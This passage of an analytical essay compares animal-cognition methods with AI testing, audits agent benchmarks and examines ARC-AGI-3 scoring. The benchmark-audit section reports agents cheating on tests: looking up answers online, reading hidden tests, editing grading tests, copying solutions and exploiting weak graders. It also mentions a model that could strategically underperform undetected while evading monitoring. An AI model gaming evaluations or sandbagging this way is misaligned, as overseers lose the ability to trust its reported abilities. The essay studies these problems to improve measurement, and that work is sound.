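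Experimenters let New Caledonian crows push down a platform with their beaks to release food, then moved the platform out of reach at the bottom of a tube. The crows dropped stones onto it. They may have understood that the platform needed a hard enough push, or they may have learned only that something had to touch it. Either would lead them to drop stones, but a crow that had learned only that something had to touch the platform should not prefer heavy objects to light ones.

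In the test described in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, the crows could choose between heavy objects of one colour, which would work the platform, and very light objects of another, which wouldn't. According to Taylor's review, none of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy ones. In an earlier study, some crows had tried to drop a feather down the tube.

This is good evidence that the crows weren't thinking about force, but it doesn't establish what they were thinking. They may have had some idea of contact, or they may have been trying to reach the platform with the stone and let go when it proved too short. The crows didn't use weight here, but that doesn't show that crows know nothing about it, since in another experiment they judged how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze.

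### The same methods applied to AI

Rane and colleagues recommend that people who test language models design controls as a hostile critic would, vary the materials, study the failures, keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism, and give the system a fair chance to succeed. To separate behaviour from mechanism, they borrow a convention from biology. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their pups, and biologists call this "functional" teaching because it works like teaching, whether or not the adults understand what the pups know. By the same convention, a tester could say that an agent with hidden reasoning functionally plans.

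Rane and colleagues tried the approach on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested transitive inference, which means inferring that "A is bigger than C" from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C". They gave the model a chain of seven items as a list of neighbouring pairs, then asked about all the possible pairs. The model was 97% correct when the items were animals in their true order of size, and 92% correct when they were random strings of characters. When the list put the animals in reverse order, contradicting their real sizes, accuracy fell to 78%. The logic was the same each time, so the model's knowledge of animals was probably interfering.

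A second experiment removed the word "bigger", as researchers must when they test pigeons. In each of 60 trials, the model chose between two unrelated words and was told only whether it was correct. It learned that A beats B, B beats C and so on through a chain of seven words. It then had to choose between words that had never appeared together, such as B and F, and was right 40% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. That may be too harsh, because nothing in the feedback implies that the words form an order, and treating each pair as a separate fact would not be a logical mistake. GPT-4o also predates today's reasoning models, so its score is weak evidence about them, but anyone could run the same experiment on a current model.

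In the first experiment, GPT-4o made fewer errors on items far apart in the chain than on close ones, as people, pigeons and monkeys do. Researchers have built both associative and rule-based models of transitive inference in animals, so this resemblance doesn't show that all four work in the same way.

Pigeons that learned a matching task with 24 pictures memorised the answers, while pigeons that learned the same task with larger sets, of up to 768, switched to a general rule. If a benchmark has only a small set of public games, developers' training may similarly produce an agent that memorises answers.

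*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a virtual arena in which an agent searches for objects that stand in for food, and experimenters can add building blocks to recreate classic animal experiments. The organisers of a 2020 competition initially kept the test tasks hidden, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a later paper on the software. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best entries did significantly worse than a child in every category except food retrieval, judging quantities and internal modelling.

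The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a comparison of AI agents with children aged 6 to 10. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were better at taking detours and at remembering that hidden objects still exist. These agents are old by AI standards, but breaking results down by ability is still a good idea, because a single average would have hidden that the agents could find their way around but lost track of things they couldn't see.

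### Where the comparison breaks down

Rane and colleagues argue that animal research already copes with minds as different as those of wasps and chimpanzees. They are replying to people who doubt that the field has much to offer the study of language models, since the models depend so heavily on text and consume so much data. The reply is a fair defence of the field's experimental designs, but not of its background assumptions. For instance, Morgan's evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect a language model to memorise before it reasons, because a model doesn't inherit its abilities from simpler ancestors as a crow does.

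Experiments are much easier to repeat with models than with apes. Each ape in Leipzig had only one first attempt at the platform, and 14 of the 20 got it right, which is too few to rule out guessing. A tester can give a thousand fresh copies of a model their first attempt, and 700 successes would rule out guessing. The tester can also change one object and rerun the experiment the same afternoon. But testing a thousand copies of one model is more like testing one ape a thousand times than testing a thousand apes, so the results may not hold for other models.

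The more serious difference is that crows cannot learn about the trap-tube from papers, whereas a language model's training data may include the original task, the upside-down trap, the two-hole version and the arguments about what they mean. A model's correct answer about an upside-down trap could therefore come from the literature. Martin-Ordas and colleagues could list the trap tasks that each of their apes had already tried, and found no sign that earlier practice with tubes had helped. Nobody outside OpenAI could list the trap tasks that Astra had already encountered.

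## Audits of agent benchmarks: scores that overstate and understate ability

A model trained on a benchmark's answers can score well without solving the problems. Agents have more ways to earn undeserved points because they can search the web, read files and run programs during a test. Auditors have recently reviewed thousands of logs to see how often this happens. They have also found agents failing tasks they were able to do.

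### How agents earn points without the ability

Contamination is hard to notice because an agent can remember an answer without doing anything suspicious, but looking up the answer during the test leaves a record. CAISI, the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, found examples in its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string. Some competitors had published their solutions, and CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 got the string from the web and one in which the older o3 did. An agent can look up answers even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so checking the dates of the training data doesn't rule this out.

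Sometimes the answer is already in the agent's workspace. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task in which the benchmark's builders left the finished repair and the hidden tests on the machine. The agent read them and submitted the finished repair as its own.

A grader may also check something easier than what the tester cares about. On CVE-Bench, another security benchmark, agents must exploit a particular known flaw in a server. In one task the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, and GPT-4o passed by overloading it. Shao and colleagues found a worse grader in WildClawBench, where an agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise, stopped, and got full marks for an empty submission.

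In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10 popular agent benchmarks for such weaknesses. They built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and then prove them by using them to score as highly as possible. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. This shows what an agent could do if it tried to cheat, but ordinary agents may not try.

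*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks, so a score of 38% on those tasks is no evidence of ability. An agent that does nothing can pass when the right response is to turn a customer down, because refusing also leaves the booking unchanged.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do in practice. This is their reply to the objection that an agent clever enough to find a loophole has solved a problem of a sort. CAISI likewise judges by the tester's intent and counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the task, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule.

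Some cases are still hard to judge. Adams, Patankar and Martin, who test models at the AI company Poolside, describe one in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. An agent working on a graphics task found a similar program on its author's website, but the program did not contain the answer. Adams and colleagues don't dismiss this as cheating, because a large part of programming is relating a new problem to one that somebody has already solved.

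### How often agents take the shortcuts

CAISI found successful cheating to be fairly rare on most of its benchmarks. In 498 tasks to fix real software bugs, o3 solved two after reading a later version of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. Attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench puzzle, but none guessed right. Some models edited the tests that would grade them, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests first. CAISI's staff confirmed each success by hand, but they may have missed others.

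All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cheat more. CAISI mentions an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no agent could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Because any point scored on such a test indicates cheating, testers can use the score to measure cheating even when an agent shows no reasoning. As a different control, Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, and the models' performance fell by about 15%.

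Shao and colleagues ran a much larger audit, covering 2,385 logs from 15 agent benchmarks. For each log, they asked whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The audit used the task's rules, the log, the submitted work and the grader's record. Software picked out events that might matter, such as the agent opening a private file. GPT-5.5 then examined each event, read more of the saved files if necessary, and gave a verdict that had to cite exact places in those files. The software rejected any verdict that cited something not in the files.

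One task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, illustrates why all three conditions matter. The agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables of data, and it could have read the expected results in a file. It ignored the file and wrote a program that actually combined the tables. Shao and colleagues recorded the exposed file as a flaw in the benchmark but did not lower the agent's score because of it.

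The worst results came from Frontier Science, a set of research questions drawn from scientific papers. Shao and colleagues found that the score overstated the agent's ability in 331 of 494 logs of passing attempts (67.0%), usually because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The two models in this part of the audit, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, made 960 attempts in total, so about 34% of all attempts ended in a misleading pass. The 67.0% is more useful to someone reading a score, because it is the share of passes they should discount.

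The judge, GPT-5.5, was fairly accurate. People labelled 53 of the Frontier Science logs by hand and found copying in 38. GPT-5.5 had caught 29 of these and wrongly flagged two of the 12 logs in which the agent worked out the answer itself.

Frontier Science is not typical, though. AutoLab's figure is similar, at 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%), but it counts tasks where a shortcut was available, including several where the agent did the work without using the shortcut. Shao and colleagues found problems in only 76 (about 4%) of the remaining 1,855 logs, even though they had chosen the logs from five of the benchmarks because those logs looked suspicious.

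To measure how much a shortcut adds to a score, Shao and colleagues compare the score with and without it:

*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>

Shao and colleagues had a suitable comparison for five cases, in which *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, out of a maximum of 1. The highest value came from the empty chapter summary. The lowest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Two of the cases came from another team's benchmark, and Shao and colleagues built one themselves to probe a weakness. These cases show that a shortcut can account for more than half of a score, but they were hand-picked, so they don't show how inflated scores usually are.

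The case they constructed is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to catch cheating by reading an agent's work. The agent gets data on several variables and must work out which ones cause which. The program that generated the data happened to list causes before their effects. An agent raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by assuming this order. Its code opened no private files and broke no rules, and a reader who didn't know how the data had been generated could find the assumption reasonable.

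### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the source of the 498 bug-fixing tasks in CAISI's logs, was for a time a standard measure of programming ability. It has 500 tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its repair passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it: models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests rejected correct repairs.

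To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, and used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the original programmer's fix. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a snippet of a description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The experiment shows that all three models remembered some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

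For the second problem, OpenAI took 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name will fail. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them and passed everything else would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

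Contamination also helps an agent more when the tests are flawed, because one that remembers the original repair will know which name to use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter, and decided to add it because the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

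### How to count an attempt to cheat

Testers who catch an agent cheating still have to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, faced this decision when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

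| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The top and bottom estimates differ by a factor of about 24 for the same model on the same tasks. METR's standard practice is to count a cheating attempt as a failure, but this may underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes assumes that Sol would have solved all of the tasks. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but then METR has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

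METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. The largest would be doubtful even without the cheating, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have changed the figures. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

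### What an average over single tries leaves out

A headline score usually averages one try per question, so it doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose model A always fails the same 3% of questions, while model B has a 3% chance of failing any question. Both score about 97%, but users can learn not to give model A the questions it fails, while model B might fail on any question.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

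The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they mostly failed because they used an ability unreliably, not because they lacked it. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so a random set of easy questions would probably produce a smaller drop. Their questions also need just one reply. Consistency matters more for an agent, which can make a mistake at any of a task's many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time.

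### Scores that are too low

Testers can also make an agent fail at something it is able to do, often through weak prompts or missing tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified when testers made little effort to bring out its abilities, and 62.2% when they made more.

 

Scores also depend on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A change of harness can easily make a bigger difference than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real advances. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a more extreme example.

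A tester can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points, because a change of harness may help one model more than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses. Agreement was 0.852 on one benchmark but 0.151 on another, where the choice of harness could largely determine which model ranked first. A harness can also be too helpful for a test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a harness that carried out every critical step itself made all the models look equally good.

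Kirgis and colleagues collected other reasons that scores understate ability from published audits. Instructions from the benchmark and the harness may contradict each other, or an agent may run out of time or tokens while still making progress. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Models also refuse some tasks, especially those that look dangerous, or stop without explanation, and graders record both as failures. A low score on a hacking benchmark may therefore reflect a model's safety training rather than a lack of skill. A model may also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could strategically underperform without being detected.

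Faulty tasks can greatly lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative for a simulated customer. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average, the 13 models they looked at succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of tasks in the full benchmark and 40.0% of the 25 sound tasks, which implies that the models almost never did so on the faulty ones.

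The corrected figure may be somewhat too high. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. This is a good way to find unfairly hard tasks, but it would not find unfairly easy ones, such as those an agent can pass by doing nothing.

### Private tasks, repaired graders and log review

A defender of benchmarks could reply that these are faults in particular tests and testers can fix them by keeping tasks private, repairing graders and reading logs.

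Private tasks seem to help prevent contamination and looking up answers. Shao and colleagues found problems in only three of 981 logs from internal test suites. But a benchmark with private tasks can still have a weak grader. CAISI found the loopholes in CVE-Bench while using its own unpublished version, which combined public and private tasks. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to audit. Anyone can look up the SWE-bench Verified task that requires a function called "get_annotation", but a similar mistake in a private benchmark could go unnoticed for years.

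Repairs work against weaknesses that testers know about. Wang and colleagues repeatedly attacked four benchmarks with BenchJack and patched the flaws it found. The share of tasks BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. But these four benchmarks had no fatal design flaws to begin with, and a more capable agent might find shortcuts that BenchJack missed.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix problems in the original SWE-bench. Three experts checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. When that version was no longer useful, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken, and the company has retracted its recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks. If only about 70% are sound, those models must have passed some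 of the broken ones. Some tests were too lax, and in other cases the models may have guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out.

Adams and colleagues became suspicious of scores on the same benchmark when one of Poolside's models improved by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, but its scores on other benchmarks did not jump. They found in the logs that the model was copying solutions from the project's history. After they removed those solutions, they found agents searching for solutions online. Testers can't cut off the internet because some tasks require it. Telling agents not to cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

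Reviewers found the cause here by reading the logs, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers will always need to do this because they can't anticipate every shortcut. Logs can also reveal problems that the score would miss even if the grader were fixed. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's policy under pressure from persistent customers.

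Reviewers also miss problems in logs. GPT-5.5 missed nine of the 38 cases of copying that people found in the Frontier Science logs, and Adams and colleagues warn that automated judges catch only the kinds of cheating they were designed to detect. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for log reviewers, acknowledges that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments and anecdotes.

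Log review is even weaker when reasoning is hidden, because reviewers can see from a log of actions that an agent looked up an answer, but not that it remembered one. In three of the 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science logs, the agent gave a memorised answer without using any tools, and Shao and colleagues treated these cases as outside the scope of their audit. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 was drawing on its memory of a software release only because it could read the model's chain of thought. Without that text, reviewers would have seen a correct repair in the log but not where it came from.

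## ARC-AGI-3: an interactive test without words or instructions

ARC Prize has published only 25 of the 135 puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 so that agents can't remember or look up solutions to the rest. The score also depends on how many moves an agent makes, so one that wins by blind trial and error scores very low. Together, these features make it harder to get a high score by accident or by cheating than on most of the benchmarks that auditors have examined.

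### How the games work

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. A language model replies with the name of an action, and ARC Prize's software takes a click as two coordinates from 0 to 63.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the test, limits the knowledge a game may require. Players need to understand that objects persist and collide, that one shape can enclose another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine rules the player has already met. A program that makes a million random moves must not win any level after the first. The designers also check that games differ. Two games are probably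 too similar if one program could solve both and be half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The test targets four abilities, and the public game tu93 requires all of them. It is a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols across nine levels. A new player sees only coloured cells and a list of controls, and has to try the controls to find out what they do (exploration). The player then has to infer rules from the results, such as what happens on meeting a guard (modelling). Nobody explains what counts as winning, so the player must work out what to aim for (goal-setting). Finally, the player has to find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal, and revise it if something unexpected happens (planning and execution).

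ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra play the game tu93 in PRO-LONG, an experimental harness in which the model can write and run programs. Astra learned the game in stages, starting with a program that found routes through the maze. It then wrote one that included the rules of combat and another that modelled the patrols, and it used a fourth to compare its predictions with what appeared on the grid. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished it.

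### Why most of the games are private

ARC Prize uses 55 of the unpublished games to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, where a developer could record the games, so ARC Prize accepts a small risk of a leak. It guards the other 55 more tightly and uses them for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and most of their rules are different.

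The ARC Prize Foundation made them different because of its experience with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two earlier tests that used static grid puzzles. It believes that leading models had practised on so many similar puzzles that even unpublished ones were no longer really new to them. Some of the evidence came from one model's chain of thought. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, in a prompt that didn't mention ARC or say which colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colour code that ARC puzzles use. If Google had withheld the reasoning, the foundation would not have had this clue.

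### How the score works

The score compares an agent's moves on each level with a human baseline. Under ARC Prize's current rules, only actions that affect the game count. Between actions, the agent can think, run programs or simulate moves as much as it likes without losing points. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (*h* ÷ *a*)²)

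An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%, for that level. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, instead of the 50% it would get without squaring.

An agent on the official leaderboard couldn't take 100 actions in this example, because ARC Prize limits costs by stopping any agent that has used five times the baseline, which here is 50 actions. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because the slowest win the rule allows is worth only 4%. However, a stopped agent also can't go on to later levels, so the rule may lower a slow starter's score by more than that.

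Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the agent completes the first *k*, then

game score = min[*C*, (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*)]

where *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the level scores, with 0 for an unfinished level, and *C* is a ceiling equal to (1 + … + *k*) ÷ (1 + … + *n*). The ceiling prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The total score is the average over all the games.

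Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 1.15 (reduced from 4.00) | 4.60 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 9.10, and dividing by 15 gives 60.7%. This is below the ceiling of 66.7% (10 ÷ 15), so the ceiling doesn't change the score. Simply counting completed levels would have given 80%.

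A middling score is therefore hard to interpret. An agent scores 62.7% if it wins every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, but it can also get 62.7% by playing most games perfectly and making no progress in the rest. ARC Prize's replays suggest that leading models are closer to the second pattern. Once a model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had instead thought that models might solve the games but would need many more actions than people.

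### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and people had one attempt at each game. They received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

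At first, the second-best player on each level set the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation switched in 2026 to the median player among those who completed the level. On at least one level, players had to choose an option before they could know which was shorter. A player who guessed wrong could no longer match the baseline, however well they reasoned afterwards. The foundation also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still have scored below 100% for the game. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

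The median has its own weaknesses. It leaves out everyone who failed the level, so the baselines for the hardest levels come from a few good players. For example, only two of 12 people finished the public game sp80. When an even number of people finish a level, the rule takes the slower of the middle two, so the slower of these two people set the baseline for the last level. ARC Prize also paid people only for finishing games, and they might have used fewer moves if it had rewarded that.

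The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game. A typical person does not finish them all. On the public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. A score of 100% is therefore far better than an ordinary person would get. Even Astra's lower score of 62.7% is probably above the human average, since it comes from the harder private games.

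The score is also a poor measure of how far an agent surpasses people. An agent reaches the 115% limit by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and one that uses half as many as the baseline gets no extra credit.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. In a preview the year before, a program called StochasticGoose had scored 12.58%. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and used the predictions to guide its search. The preview used only three hidden games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but search can earn some points even under a rule that penalises it.

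Scores then rose quickly. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test with 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this figure and Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

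The standard harness keeps only the notes that a model includes in its replies. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves Astra's opaque reasoning state between moves and replaces long histories with a condensed version. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
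|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

OpenAI quoted the best of the six adapter results, 99.9%, but the choice hardly matters because the average is 98.3%. The 99.9% is also much easier to interpret than 62.7%, because it means Astra must have finished every level of every game. Failing just the last level of a six-level game lowers an agent's average over 55 games by about half a percentage point, and 99.9% is only 0.1 points below a perfect score.

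At "max" effort with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is the most informative result for anyone who can't see its reasoning, because an agent that tries things at random, or searches by making moves in the game, needs more moves than a person who thinks first. Astra needed about half as many, so it must have worked out many of the consequences of its moves before making them, or already known a lot about games of this kind. The number of moves doesn't show whether it did that work in withheld text or in internal states that were never text.

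### Prior practice

Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for everything a system has practised before a test, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the moves the system makes during the test. ARC Prize acknowledges in its paper that a developer could train a model on many artificial games that resemble the test's. It can keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard if it knows about them, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

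Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found signs of such practice in Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reports. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

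Kamradt's reply is fair, because one familiar puzzle and one unfamiliar one are weak evidence. They also involve a different company's model, so we can infer little about Astra from them. Still, Ning's comparison is the right kind of test. A model that is good at reasoning about new games in general should keep its advantage on games by other designers, while one that has mostly practised the genre should lose some of its advantage as the rules become less familiar.

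### Which score measures the model?

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about this before Astra existed. When OpenAI changed the memory settings for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that tests should use the same settings as its customers, since it trains its models to retain their private reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it gives every company's model the same conditions to keep the comparison fair.

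The foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The gain from such a harness may come from the people who designed it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize refuses to credit models for human intelligence built into a task-specific system.

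That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. It lets Astra keep and reuse its own work, much as the human players remembered their recent thoughts. The version of the standard harness that OpenAI criticised in July retained far less than a person would. Its limit of 175,000 characters left room for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, while people need about 50 actions for level 6 of the public game vc33. The adapter score is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can solve the games when comparing it with people, as it is by Harding and Sharadin's standard.

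The standard score measures something narrower: how well a model plays when it can remember only what it chooses to write down. This is a useful skill, and models differ in it. ARC Prize's results of 4 December 2026 include both figures for two newer models, and the standard harness puts Claude Fable 5.2 in first place:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
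| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from the foundation's list of November results. The list doesn't name the harness, but Fable 5.2 presumably used the adapter, since this result is so far above the standard score.

With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4%. It still separates weaker models in the same list, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 (72.4%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (35.0%), an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.8%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (2.8%).

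Comparisons over time need care even within the standard harness. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward, and this change may account for some of the improvement since March.

### What "none" does and does not rule out

Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at "max". Taken at face value, these scores mean that Astra could solve nearly all the games without a private chain of thought, and that memory mattered more than how much it thought before each move.

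The result counts against the idea that Astra needs long private deliberation before every move. It doesn't show that Astra solved the games silently, because the model can still write notes in its replies at the "none" setting. The setting also doesn't remove the hidden reasoning within each forward pass.

The size of the gap is also surprising. At "none", the adapter raised Astra's score by 61.5 points, even though a model that writes no private reasoning should have none for the adapter to preserve. The condensed history may have produced almost all of the gain. If Astra writes that history itself, doing so may also help it reason. Alternatively, "none" may not switch off all private reasoning, and the opaque state may have carried some useful work from move to move. ARC Prize can't tell which explanation is right because it can't read the state. OpenAI could test them by running the adapter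 at "none" with the condensed history but without the opaque state, and then with the state but without the history.

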